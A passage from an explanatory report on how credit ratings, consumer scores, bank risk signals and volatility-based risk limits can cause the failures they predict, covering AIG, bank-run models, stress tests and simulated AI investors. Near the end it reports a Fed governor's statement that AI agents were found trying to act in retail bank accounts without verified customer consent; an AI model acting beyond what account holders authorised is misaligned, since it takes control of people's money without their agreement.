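| Risky project | 125 | 5 | 8 | Risky |

Investors who expect the risky project ask for 125 because they will receive it only 80% of the time. If the owners must repay 125, the safe project leaves them very little, so they prefer to take the risky one with the investors' money. Either expectation turns out to be correct once investors hold it, but expecting the safe project leads to no defaults, while expecting the risky one leads to a 20% chance of default.

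An agency can steer the company toward the safe project by giving it a good rating for as long as it keeps to that project. When an agency puts a company on credit watch, it announces that it may change the rating. Boot and colleagues treat this as an implicit contract in which the company can act to keep its rating. The arrangement works only if enough investors base their decisions on the rating. Manso's harmful loop depends on the same reliance, so rules against mechanical reliance on ratings could weaken the good effect along with the bad one.

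The two models differ mainly in what the company can do about a threatened downgrade. In the first it can only pay or default, whereas in the second it can make itself safer. A company on credit watch for three months may have time to sell a division or cancel a dividend, but a company that contractually owes cash the day after a downgrade does not.

### Rating triggers and AIG

Some rating triggers raise a loan's interest rate instead of requiring collateral. Manso cites a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's in which 87.5% of firms reported having triggers in their financial contracts. Moody's began asking about triggers after the late-2001 collapse of the energy company Enron, which had several.

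Agencies were unsure how to treat these rating triggers. Days after Enron's collapse, Standard & Poor's explained why it usually left them out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Under that policy, two otherwise equal companies got the same rating even if only one had a trigger that could bankrupt it. Standard & Poor's revised its position in 2004. By then, Moody's had chosen a stress test in which a company must show that it could survive if all its triggers went off.

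Manso objects that a company can fail this test and still deserve a good rating. The invented company that earns 8 would fail the test because it cannot pay 10, but with a safe rating it would never have to pay 10. An agency that downgrades every company that fails the test may therefore cause the defaults it is testing for. Agencies seem to be aware of this danger. Manso cites a 2010 study by Kraft, which found them reluctant to downgrade borrowers with rating triggers.

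The insurer American International Group (AIG) hit its rating triggers in September 2008. One of its subsidiaries had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt goes bad, on securities backed by mortgages. The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral as those securities lost value, and more if its own rating fell. On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three large agencies downgraded AIG by two or three grades. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later reported that the downgrades set off another $13 billion in collateral calls. AIG's own estimate, in its report for that quarter, was more than $20 billion, including payments on contracts that its counterparties could now end. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

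AIG was already short of cash before the downgrades. Falling mortgage prices had forced it to post collateral for months, and firms that had borrowed securities from it were returning them and asking for their cash back. The downgrades made the shortage much worse within a day. AIG might well have needed a rescue even without the triggers, though it would probably have had more time to arrange one.

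### Separating the rating from the borrower

Weak borrowers get bad ratings and also default more often, so a link between ratings and defaults does not show that ratings cause defaults. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where a rating changed without any change in the borrower. In April 1982, for example, Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones, so that some A-rated companies became A1 and others A3. Manso reports that Kliger and Sarig studied this change and found that bond yields moved in the direction the new grades implied.

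*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule known as the sovereign ceiling, under which agencies seldom rate a company above the government of its home country. When agencies downgrade the government, they therefore tend to downgrade companies rated at or above its level, while companies with lower ratings can keep them. The rule is useful for research because it affects the stronger companies, whereas one would expect a normal recession to hurt the weaker ones more.

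The study compared 73 companies rated at or above their government with similar companies rated just below it, matched on country, year, size, debt, cash flow and dependence on government spending, among other things. In the year of the downgrade, investment by the first group fell by 8.9 percentage points, from 26.6% to 17.7% of capital, while investment by the comparison companies fell by 2.6 points. Net borrowing by the first group fell from 7.5% to 2.4% of assets, while the comparison companies' fell by 2.3 points, though Almeida and colleagues consider the borrowing evidence statistically weaker. Gillum (2017), who summarised the study for the CFA Institute, reports that the first group's bond yields rose by 0.34 points more than the comparison companies' within three months and by 0.61 points more within six.

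Gillum also reports that the two groups did not diverge when governments had fiscal difficulties without a downgrade. This suggests that the rating caused the divergence, rather than the government's troubles hurting its largest companies directly. The sample is small, and most of the downgrades came during financial crises, when companies could not easily raise money elsewhere. The effect would probably be smaller in calmer times.

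Banks can pass the effect on to their customers. Adelino and Ferreira (2014) applied the same comparison to banks and found that those at the ceiling cut lending and raised loan rates more than similar banks below it. According to CCSI's *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026), the ceiling still limits the ratings of borrowers in emerging economies, which affects the cost and length of the loans they can get from abroad.

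The best evidence on undeserved upgrades comes from American local government. Moody's had long graded municipal bonds on a separate, harsher scale. In April and May 2010 it moved them to the scale it used for other issuers, which raised ratings by up to three grades on bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion. According to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*, the change affected over 18,000 municipal entities, and investors took the higher grades as a sign of lower risk, although the risk had not changed.

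In a draft of *The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (2015), Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira compared municipalities that gained from the change with those whose grades already fitted the common scale. Moody's ratings rose half a grade more in the first group. Ratings of the same bonds by Standard & Poor's, which had not changed its scale, showed no significant difference, so the upgraded municipalities had probably not become safer. Over the next three years, the upgraded municipalities' volume of new bonds grew about 22% more at the county level, and the yields they offered fell about 0.4 percentage points more. On an average bond issue of $4.5 million, that saves $18,000 a year.

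In the year of the change, local government employment grew by about 6% more in the upgraded places, and private employment by about 3% more, mainly in shops, restaurants, health and education. In the published version, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) estimate that each extra dollar of spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each job cost $20,000 a year.

Together the two studies are good evidence for the first steps of the feedback loop, since a change of rating alone altered the cost of credit and then how borrowers behaved. Neither study measured whether defaults changed. They could have risen or fallen, because a company that invests less may earn less later but also keeps more cash for its creditors, and a town that borrows more has a larger income but also a larger debt.

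### When a bad mark disappears from a consumer's record

American law provides a similar test for consumers. Credit bureaus have to delete a bankruptcy from a person's report after ten years, so the person's score improves on a day when nothing else about them has changed.

In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, Musto (2004) used Experian's credit records from 1994 to 1997 to follow about 44,000 people who had once gone bankrupt. Deleting the bankruptcy from a person's record mattered most to those with otherwise good records. People who had ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles moved past another 19% of the population, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. New cards began to appear on reports roughly six months after the deletion, because card issuers search credit bureaus' files for people to send offers to.

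Musto found that by September 1997, people whose bankruptcy mark had been deleted owed $8,208 more than their earlier records predicted, had lower scores than predicted, and were more often at least 30 days late on a debt. He concluded that lenders had given them too much credit. If the mark had been driving people into default by cutting off their credit, deleting it should have reduced defaults. For these borrowers, the bad score seems to have limited the debt they could run up, so if anything it made the default it predicted less likely.

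Musto's long-run comparison has a weakness, because it compares former bankrupts with people who had never been bankrupt, and the two groups may diverge even when their scores start out equal. *Bad Credit, No Problem* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2020) uses a closer comparison, between two groups of former bankrupts. Credit bureaus delete Chapter 13 bankruptcies after seven years and Chapter 7 bankruptcies after ten, so after seven years only the Chapter 7 filers still have the bankruptcy on their credit reports.

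In a sample of roughly 300,000 people, the deletion raised scores by 9 points from an average of 594. Three years later, card limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of almost half, and balances were $781 higher. Dobbie and colleagues found no sign of the later harm that Musto reported. They also found almost no benefit beyond credit. Using tax records, they could rule out a rise in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points.

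They report that the deletion lowered the chance of default from 32% to about 29%, but the lower figure is just the default rate that usually goes with a score 9 points higher. It does not show that fewer people defaulted. Testing for a self-fulfilling effect would require counting actual defaults in both groups.

Other studies suggest that the size of the effect depends on the place and time:

- In Sweden, Bos, Breza and Liberman found that removing records of default raised employment by about 3 percentage points and earnings by about 7% over the next year. Dobbie and colleagues, who report this result, suggest that a bad mark counts for more in Sweden because far fewer people there fall behind on debts.
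- Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, found that limits on newly opened cards rose by about 30% after a bankruptcy mark disappeared, but they found no robust rise in people's total borrowing.
- Cohen-Cole and Duygan-Bump found that Americans could borrow easily after a bankruptcy in 2003 and 2004, and much less so in 2007, when credit was tightening.

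Deleting a mark also affects people who never had one. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. Liberman and colleagues found that lenders could no longer tell these people from others with otherwise similar records, so they treated the two groups more alike. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among those who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that deleting the American bankruptcy mark helps former bankrupts substantially and reduces total welfare only modestly.

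The evidence is therefore against a large self-fulfilling effect for credit cards in the United States. The extra interest would also be small for the former bankrupts in the study by Dobbie and colleagues. They owed an average of $1,819 on their cards before the deletion, so four extra percentage points would cost them about $73 a year. The same increase would cost the invented company 4 a year, half its earnings. A score is most likely to cause a default where debts are large compared with income and interest rates change soon after the score does.

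### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Most lenders cannot tell from their own records whether their scores are too harsh, because they see repayments only from people they lent to. Suppose a lender rejects every applicant with a predicted default rate above 10%, and its model is wrong about two groups of 500 people.

| Group | Predicted default rate | True default rate at the lender's usual terms | Decision | What the lender observes |
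|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 12% | Lends | 60 defaults where it expected 25 |
| B | 12% | 5% | Rejects | Nothing |

The lender soon finds its mistake about group A and corrects the score, but it never finds its mistake about group B, because people who don't get a loan can't repay it or default on it. Retraining on the lender's own loans therefore corrects scores that were too lenient but not scores that were too harsh.

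A credit bureau can show a lender whether some of the applicants it rejected repaid loans from other lenders, but it has no such record for applicants who could not borrow anywhere. A rejected applicant who defaults on a loan at 30% interest elsewhere might have repaid the same loan at 10%. If the first lender treats that default as proof that it was right to refuse, it overlooks that its refusal may have helped to cause the default.

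When bankruptcy marks are deleted, lenders approve some people they would otherwise have turned down, which partly shows how rejected applicants would have repaid. Dobbie and colleagues could still see the deleted marks in their data. Among people with the same earlier credit scores, those with a deleted mark were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years, compared with an average of 19.3% for people who had never filed for bankruptcy. For mortgages the gap was 11.1 points, compared with an average of 11.7%. Lenders therefore had good reason to treat the mark as a warning. The result covers only people whose bankruptcy was at least seven years old and cannot show how applicants rejected for other reasons would have repaid.

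## How a public warning can start a run

Unlike a lender rejecting an applicant, a depositor who sees a bad score for a bank has to consider what others will do, because the bank may survive if few people withdraw and fail if many do. A public score can therefore start a run even if depositors learn nothing new about the bank from it, as long as each expects the others to withdraw.

### Why waiting depends on the other depositors

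*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, set out the standard model of bank runs. Banks let depositors withdraw at any time but lend most of the money for years. This usually works because only a few depositors need their money at any one time. But even a sound bank cannot pay everybody at once.

Suppose that 100 depositors each put £100 into a bank, which keeps £2,000 in cash and lends £8,000. The loans will bring in £9,600 if the bank holds them until they are due, but only half their face value if it sells them early. A depositor can take out £100 now or wait and receive £110. Twenty depositors need their money now, and the other 80 can wait.

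| Number who withdraw now | What each of them gets | What each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £100 | £110 |
| 31 | £100 | About £101 |
| 32 | £100 | About £99 |
| 50 | £100 | £48 |
| 60 | £100 | Nothing |
| 100 | £100 for the first 60, nothing for the rest | Nobody waits |

A depositor does better by waiting if they expect at most 31 others to withdraw, and by withdrawing if they expect more. Either expectation can come true, so the bank has two equilibria, calm and a run, even though its loans are equally good in both. If just 12 of the 80 patient depositors withdraw, the rest do better by withdrawing too.

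Diamond and Dybvig considered two remedies. The bank can stop paying out after the first 20 withdrawals, which works if it knows how many people really need their money. Alternatively, the government can insure deposits. As Merton had argued, this removes the reason to run, so in the model the insurance costs the government nothing.

The model does not determine which of the two outcomes will occur. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that depositors might base their expectations on anything they all observe, such as a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a gloomy government forecast or even sunspots. Depositors could use a published risk score in the same way.

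### Private signals and a public score

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found that the second outcome often disappears if depositors are slightly unsure how strong the bank is. In their approach, known as global games, each participant gets a private signal that nobody else sees, and there can also be a public signal that everyone sees. *Crises and Prices* (2006), by Angeletos and Werning, sets out the condition under which only one outcome remains.

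Let θ be the bank's strength, the largest share of depositors whose withdrawal it can survive. Each depositor sees a private estimate of θ with a typical error of σx, and all of them see a public score z with a typical error of σz. A higher score indicates a stronger bank. Depositors withdraw if they think the chance of failure is greater than c, which represents the cost of withdrawing needlessly, such as lost interest.

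If everyone knew θ exactly, any bank with a strength between 0 and 1 could either survive or suffer a run. Private signals can remove this ambiguity step by step. A depositor with a very bad signal withdraws whatever the others do, because the bank looks certain to fail anyway. A depositor with a slightly better signal expects those people to withdraw and so withdraws too, and this chain of reasoning continues upwards to better signals. A similar chain starts with depositors who have very good signals and stay, and continues downwards. If the two chains meet, everyone with a signal below a single cutoff x* withdraws and everyone above it stays.

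The cutoff determines a failure point θ*, the strength below which the bank fails. At that strength the share of depositors with signals below x* is exactly θ*, so

x* = θ* + σx Φ⁻¹(θ*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A depositor whose signal is exactly x* must also think that the chance of failure is c. Combining the two requirements gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − kθ* = C − kz, with k = σx / σz²,

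where C depends on c and on the two errors but not on the score. On the left-hand side, the first term rises with a slope of at least √(2π), about 2.51, and the second falls with a slope of k. If k is no larger than √(2π), the left-hand side never falls, so only one θ* solves the equation. There is therefore a single outcome for every possible score if and only if

σx / σz² ≤ √(2π).

If k is larger, some scores give three solutions. The middle one is unstable because a small change in expectations sends depositors towards one of the other two.

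The table shows two public scores of different accuracy. In both cases, private signals have an error of 1 and depositors withdraw if they think failure is more likely than not (c = 0.5).

| Error of the public score | σx / σz² | Failure point if the score is 0.5 | Failure point if the score is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.03 or 0.97 | 0.003 |

There is only one possible outcome with the less accurate score, but there are two with the more accurate score when it is between about 0.41 and 0.59. In that range, a bank that could survive losing half its depositors is safe if people expect calm and fails if they expect a run.

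Depositors use a public risk score both to estimate the bank's strength and, because everyone has seen the same number, to guess what other depositors think. Their private signals are a poor guide to other people's views. As the score becomes more accurate, depositors rely less on their private signals and can predict one another better, which makes it easier for them all to run or all to stay.

Greater accuracy is a danger to banks with middling scores, but it still helps a bank with a clearly good one. At a score of 0.7, the more accurate version lowers the failure point from 0.23 to almost zero.

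Only strengths from 0 to 1 are in doubt, so an error of 0.8 is very large, and the depositors in the table know very little. If their private signals have an error of only 0.1, two outcomes are possible once the public score's error falls below about 0.2. The score can be much less accurate than each depositor's own information and still allow a run.

The condition also describes loop gain, the ratio of each round's effect to the previous one's. Suppose the less accurate score slips from 0.50 to 0.49. Depositors think the bank is a little weaker, more of them withdraw, and the failure point rises by about 0.0045. Depositors then realise that the bank will fail at a higher strength than they had assumed, so still more of them withdraw. Each round adds about 0.73 times as much as the previous one, and the failure point rises by about 0.017 in total. With the more accurate score, starting from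 a failure point of 0.5, each round adds about 1.4 times as much as the previous one, so the expected failure point moves away from 0.5 until it settles near 0.03 or 0.97.

Even when only one outcome is possible, it can be a run. Angeletos and Werning show that as private signals become very precise while the public score's error stays the same, the failure point approaches 1 − c, whatever the score is. If depositors withdraw at a 10% chance of failure, c is 0.1, and a bank then fails unless it could survive 90% of them withdrawing.

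### Public signals that come from the market

The condition treats the accuracy of the public score as fixed. Angeletos and Werning argue that this assumption is often wrong, because people watch market prices during a crisis, and those prices reflect traders' private information. During 2001, for example, newspapers and investor reports followed the fall in Argentine bank deposits and in the forward price of the peso, until the country devalued, defaulted and suspended bank payments.

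In Angeletos and Werning's model, people trade an asset before deciding whether to run. If their private signals become more precise, they trade more heavily on them and the price becomes more informative. The price's error is proportional to the square of the private error, σx, so halving σx cuts the price's error to a quarter and raises the ratio in the condition eightfold. Better private information therefore makes it more likely that two outcomes are possible, the reverse of its effect when the public score's accuracy is fixed. Angeletos and Werning obtain similar results when people see roughly how many others are acting, as depositors do when they watch a queue.

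The result matters for default probabilities that a model computes from share prices. The score can become a stronger public signal because traders have learned more, even if the provider never changes the formula.

Depositors act on how accurate they think a score is, so if they overrate a poor score, they can coordinate on it as if it were precise. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, makes a related argument about prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. The paper cites a comparison of platforms during the 2024 US election in which the most visible platform was the least accurate.

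Nechepurenko proposes that a prediction market price affects behaviour more if its movement lasts and many traders agree on it. After the June 2024 presidential debate, the price of a contract on a Trump victory jumped by about 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above its starting level. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, the price jumped by a similar amount and stayed up for all four hours. Nechepurenko predicts that the second jump had more influence on donors and journalists. The paper did not measure their reactions, and it estimated the index behind this prediction partly from qualitative evidence.

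### The 1932 list and Northern Rock

In January 1932, during the Depression, the US Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to lend to troubled banks and other firms. The corporation kept its loans confidential at first. In July Congress required monthly reports on them, and in August newspapers began printing the names of borrowers, including banks.

In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2018), Sriya Anbil compared banks on these partial lists with banks that had also borrowed but were not listed. She found that the listed banks lost about 5% to 7% more of their deposits. Because both groups had borrowed, the gap probably reflects the publicity more than the need for a loan. The comparison does not show why depositors left. Some may have learned from the list that their bank was weak, while others may have thought it sound but expected their neighbours to withdraw.

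The list could also hurt banks that never appeared on it, since a bank that feared publicity might delay borrowing until it was too late. In a 1995 study, James Butkiewicz found that the Corporation's loans reduced bank failures at first, but that the benefit disappeared after publication began.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows how depositors can react badly to a statement meant to reassure them. The bank got only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers and borrowed most of the rest in money markets, which stopped functioning normally on 9 August 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next morning, the authorities confirmed the support and said the regulator considered the bank solvent. Customers queued outside the branches and withdrew about £1 billion that day.

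The official statement contained good news about the bank's assets and bad news about its cash, and savers had reason to care more about the cash. Deposit insurance covered all of the first £2,000 but only 90% of the next £33,000, so someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300 and might have to wait months for the rest. Television pictures of the queues then became another public signal. The queues ended after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the deposits.

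Northern Rock was already in trouble before the announcement. In *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009), Shin pointed out that professional lenders had stopped renewing their loans to the bank, which was why it needed help. The savers' run came about a month after this less visible run by lenders. Publicity probably explains the timing and speed of the savers' run better than it explains the bank's failure.

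### When disclosure calms depositors

In 2009, American regulators published far more about banks than the 1932 lists had contained, and no run followed. They tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession, and on 7 May they published the results for each one. They projected total losses of about $600 billion over two years and required ten of the companies to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

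The regulators named weak banks, as the newspapers had in 1932. But they also told each bank how much capital it needed, and the Treasury had promised to supply any that private investors would not. Depositors at the ten banks therefore had reason to expect their bank to become stronger. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later called the tests one of the turning points of the crisis. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much.

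It is hard to say how much of the calm came from the tests. Share prices had already started rising in March, two months before the results, and the Federal Reserve was buying assets on a large scale. Europe's more lenient tests gave little lasting reassurance. In July 2010, regulators failed only seven of 91 banks, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The large Irish banks passed, but within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

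*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, works out when a regulator should disclose what it knows about banks. A simplified example shows the main result. Ten banks each have to sell an asset for at least £100 million to survive a coming shock. The strong banks' assets are worth £120 million each and the weak banks' £70 million, but only the regulator knows which banks are strong. Buyers pay the average value of the assets in whatever group a bank appears to belong to.

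| State of the banks | Survivors if the regulator publishes nothing | Survivors if it publishes everything | Survivors under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven strong, three weak | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Four strong, six weak | 0 | 4 | 6 |

In the good state, the average asset is worth £105 million, so every bank survives if the regulator discloses nothing. Full disclosure would cause the three weak ones to fail. In the bad state, the average is £90 million, and all the banks fail if the regulator discloses nothing. The regulator then does best by giving a pass to the four strong banks and two of the weak ones. The assets of these six banks are worth about £103 million on average, which is enough for all of them to survive. A seventh pass would lower the average below £100 million, and all seven would fail.

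The regulator deliberately makes the grade less informative than it could be, but buyers know the rule and pay the right average price, so they are not deceived. The strong banks lose money, since each sells an asset worth £120 million for about £103 million. If they know their own quality, they may refuse to sell at that price, and Goldstein and Leitner find that the regulator may then need more than two grades. The regulator must also keep to its rule after seeing the results, which could be difficult if a bank that passed later fails.

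These conclusions concern what to publish, and a supervisor can also warn a bank in confidence.

### Three outcomes of a crash forecast

Forecasters of stock market crashes face the same difficulty without the power to order anyone to raise capital. The physicist Didier Sornette has argued that crashes build up over months or years as traders imitate one another, and that the build-up leaves a pattern in prices. Sornette, in *Critical Market Crashes* (2003), describes what may happen after somebody publishes a correct forecast of a crash:

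- Investors ignore it and the market crashes. The forecast was right but helped nobody, and critics put it down to luck.
- Everyone believes it and sells, which causes the crash. The forecast is self-fulfilling, and critics credit the panic instead of the theory.
- Enough investors take it seriously to reduce their holdings in good time, and the bubble deflates gently. The forecast is self-defeating and looks wrong.

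The second and third outcomes differ mainly in how many people sell and, as in the gilt market, how quickly. A forecaster who wants the third outcome therefore needs people to believe the warning, but not all at once.

Sornette thinks that if traders learned to read the warning signs of a crash, they would act on them and on the knowledge that others were acting on them too, but crashes would probably still happen. He notes that traders see only a few great crashes in a lifetime and so have little chance to learn.

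The three outcomes make it hard to judge a forecaster, who can excuse a failed forecast by saying that it might have prevented the event. In January 1999, Sornette and Anders Johansen correctly predicted in public that Japan's Nikkei index would rise by about 50% within a year. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that American shares would rise until early 2003 at the latest and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. Instead, the S&P 500 index gained about a quarter in 2003. Nothing suggests that investors had sold because of the forecast, so it was probably just wrong. Sornette's group later tried sealing its forecasts until the predicted date had passed.

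### Experiments with AI investors

AI systems that decide for investors may react to a warning differently from people. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor in a simulated mutual fund. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), their article published by the European Central Bank, summarises their 2025 working paper, *Ex Machina*. Each investor decided independently whether to redeem its shares (take its money out) or stay. As in models of bank runs, a weak fund failed whatever the investors did, a strong one could survive even if all of them redeemed, and the survival of a fund in between depended on their choices.

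The first kind of investor used Q-learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and keeps an estimate of the reward from each. These investors all redeemed, even when the fund could have survived a full run and they had no good reason to redeem.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. Suppose that redeeming always returns £1, while staying returns £1.50 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Staying is better because it returns £1.35 on average. But if the program moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, a single default cuts an estimate of £1.35 to about 68p. The program then redeems, and while it does so it gets no new results from staying that could correct the estimate. Random trials of staying can provide those results, but if other programs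 have started to redeem by then, staying may really have become worse.

The second kind of investor was a large language model that read a description of the situation and wrote out its reasoning. These investors never redeemed from a strong fund. When a fund was of middling strength, their choices were hard to predict, even though they were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues used another language model to read the written reasoning and found that the investors had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Economic theory allows two outcomes for funds of this strength, and the instructions gave the models no reason to prefer either.

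When Anand and colleagues gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate private signal about the fund, the models' beliefs became more alike and they tended to take the same action, as the theory of global games predicts. The differing signals led to agreement because they gave each model a reason to settle on one of two equally plausible expectations. The signals made no difference to the Q-learning investors, which had learned from past payoffs.

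The comparison shows that two AI systems with the same goal can react very differently to the same fund. It is weaker evidence of how often real runs would occur, because the Q-learning programs learned in a small artificial market where early defaults had a lasting effect, and a firm could train its program differently. The language models' written reasoning may also not fully explain their choices.

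### Agents that move deposits

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has warned that AI agents could make bank runs faster (Barr 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). In a speech at a conference in Milan on 16 November, he said that agents could spot differences in interest rates or "stability signals" and move customers' money by themselves, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Charles 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). Banks and regulators would then have too little time to respond. A published risk score is an obvious example of such a signal.

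Recent bank runs were fast even without AI agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023, and had asked for roughly another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Agents could further shorten the time between a warning and a withdrawal, because customers would not have to see the news or log in themselves.

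Agents could also make a run more likely by making it easier to move money, which lowers c in the global-games model. With precise private signals, reducing c from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the failure point from 0.7 to 0.9, so a bank that could survive the withdrawal of 80% of its depositors would go from surviving to failing. Deposit insurance would still remove the fear of loss for most households, but it would not stop agents from moving insured deposits to banks that paid slightly more interest, and those withdrawals can also leave a bank short of cash.

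Barr described the faster runs as a possibility, but according to Charles, he said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the banks could not verify that the customer had agreed. He did not name the banks or say how often this had happened. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he described generative AI as not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

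Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a salient risk. This figure only weakly supports the warning about runs, because the survey worries Reuters lists are cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that AI agents will soon move large amounts of consumers' deposits out of their banks. Inertia may protect banks less once customers have authorised agents to move their money, because the agents could then act without customers having to do anything more. Agents that behaved like the language models in the experiments would keep deposits in strong banks, but their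 response to a middling bank would be unpredictable.

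## How risk limits turn measured volatility into forced selling

A trader who has reached a risk limit usually has to sell, whereas a depositor who sees a bad score can wait. A sharp fall in prices raises measured volatility, which can push traders over limits such as a trading desk's VaR cap and force them to sell. If many sell together, prices fall again and the cycle repeats.

### Three limits with the same effect

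A VaR limit caps a holding at

maximum holding = R / (kσ),

where R is the capital available for losses and σ is the volatility. The multiplier k reflects how cautious the rule is. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) puts it at about 2.33 for a 99% one-day VaR if returns follow a normal distribution. Suppose a trading desk must keep its VaR below £1 million. If its shares typically move 0.63% a day, it can hold about £68 million of them. If daily volatility rises to 0.96%, it can hold only £45 million.

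A fund with a volatility target aims for swings of a fixed size, such as 10% a year. It sets the fraction of its money held in shares by dividing that target by the shares' estimated volatility. A trading desk with a risk limit also divides by estimated volatility to find the most it can hold, so a given rise in volatility reduces the fund's target holding and the desk's cap by the same percentage. The fund adjusts its holding whenever the estimate changes, but the desk sells only if it was already close to its cap.

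Margin requirements limit borrowing. Suppose an investor buys £100 of shares with £20 of their own money and £80 of borrowed money, and the lender requires a margin of 20%. If the shares lose 3%, the investor's stake falls to £17, which is enough to hold only £85 of shares. The investor must then add cash or sell £12 of shares. If the lender also raises the margin to 25% because prices have become more volatile, the £17 is enough to hold only £68 of shares, and an investor who adds no cash must sell £29.

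### Two rounds of selling, worked through

Many risk models update their estimate of volatility each day with a formula such as

σ²(new) = 0.94σ² + 0.06r²,

where r is the day's return. Take a fund that targets 10% volatility a year, or 0.63% a day, and holds only shares with exactly that volatility. One day the shares fall by 3%. In squared percentage points, the new estimate is 0.94 × 0.63² + 0.06 × 3², or about 0.91. Its square root is 0.96% a day, which is about 15% a year. The fund may now keep only 10/15.2 of its money in shares, so it must sell about 34% of its holding.

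The latest return has a weight of only 6%, but the estimate uses its square, so a large move dominates the result. Squaring also removes the sign, so the fund would sell after a 3% rise too. That sale would hold the price back, while a sale after a fall pushes it down further.

A single fund would barely move the market. Suppose instead that funds with this rule own £50 billion of shares, and that every £10 billion they sell lowers the price by 1%. After the 3% fall they own £48.5 billion and have to sell £16.5 billion, which lowers the price by another 1.65%. The loop gain of this round is the second price fall divided by the first, 1.65 / 3 = 0.55.

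How long the selling lasts depends on how often the funds recalculate their volatility estimate. If they do it once a day, the extra 1.65% fall counts as the next day's return and raises the estimate only to 16%. The funds sell another £1.6 billion and the price falls by a further 0.16%, so the gain of the second round is 0.09. On the third day the estimate drops and they begin to buy back. If they recalculate during the first day, however, the formula treats both falls as one return of 4.65%, and the selling continues for longer.

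| Round on the same day | Total fall so far | Estimated yearly volatility | Funds sell | Further fall | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 15.2% | £16.5 billion | 1.65% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 4.65% | 20.5% | £8.1 billion | 0.81% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 5.46% | 23.3% | £2.7 billion | 0.27% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 5.73% | 24.3% | £0.8 billion | 0.08% | 0.29 |

The total fall settles at about 5.8%, almost twice the original shock. The formula s / (1 − g) with a constant gain of 0.55 would give 6.7%, which is too high because the funds have less to sell in each round. If the funds had owned £100 billion, the first-round gain would have been about 1.1.

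The gain also depends on the size of the shock. A fall of 0.63% leaves the volatility estimate unchanged, so the funds sell nothing and the gain is zero. Someone who measured the gain in an ordinary month would therefore find no feedback.

### The model of Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand

The worked example takes the price impact as given and ignores traders who foresee the sales, but the model in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* includes that foresight. In the model, banks and other financial firms trade with value investors, who buy more as the price falls and whose random changes in demand are the outside shocks. The firms must keep their VaR no higher than their capital (V). Danielsson and colleagues made the firms indifferent to risk, so any amplification must come from the limit rather than from risk aversion.

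When losses reduce V, the limit tightens and the firms sell, as though they had become more afraid of risk. At the fixed point, where expected and actual volatility are equal, volatility is

σ = σ₀ × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w), with w = α²δ / V.

Here σ₀ is the volatility the market would have without the firms, α is the strictness of the VaR limit, and δ is the size of the value investors' sector. Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral. Danielsson and colleagues illustrate the formula with σ₀ = 40%, α = 5 and δ = 0.5, which gives these results:

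| Capital of the financial firms (V) | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 40% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 12 | 30% |
| 19 | 13% |

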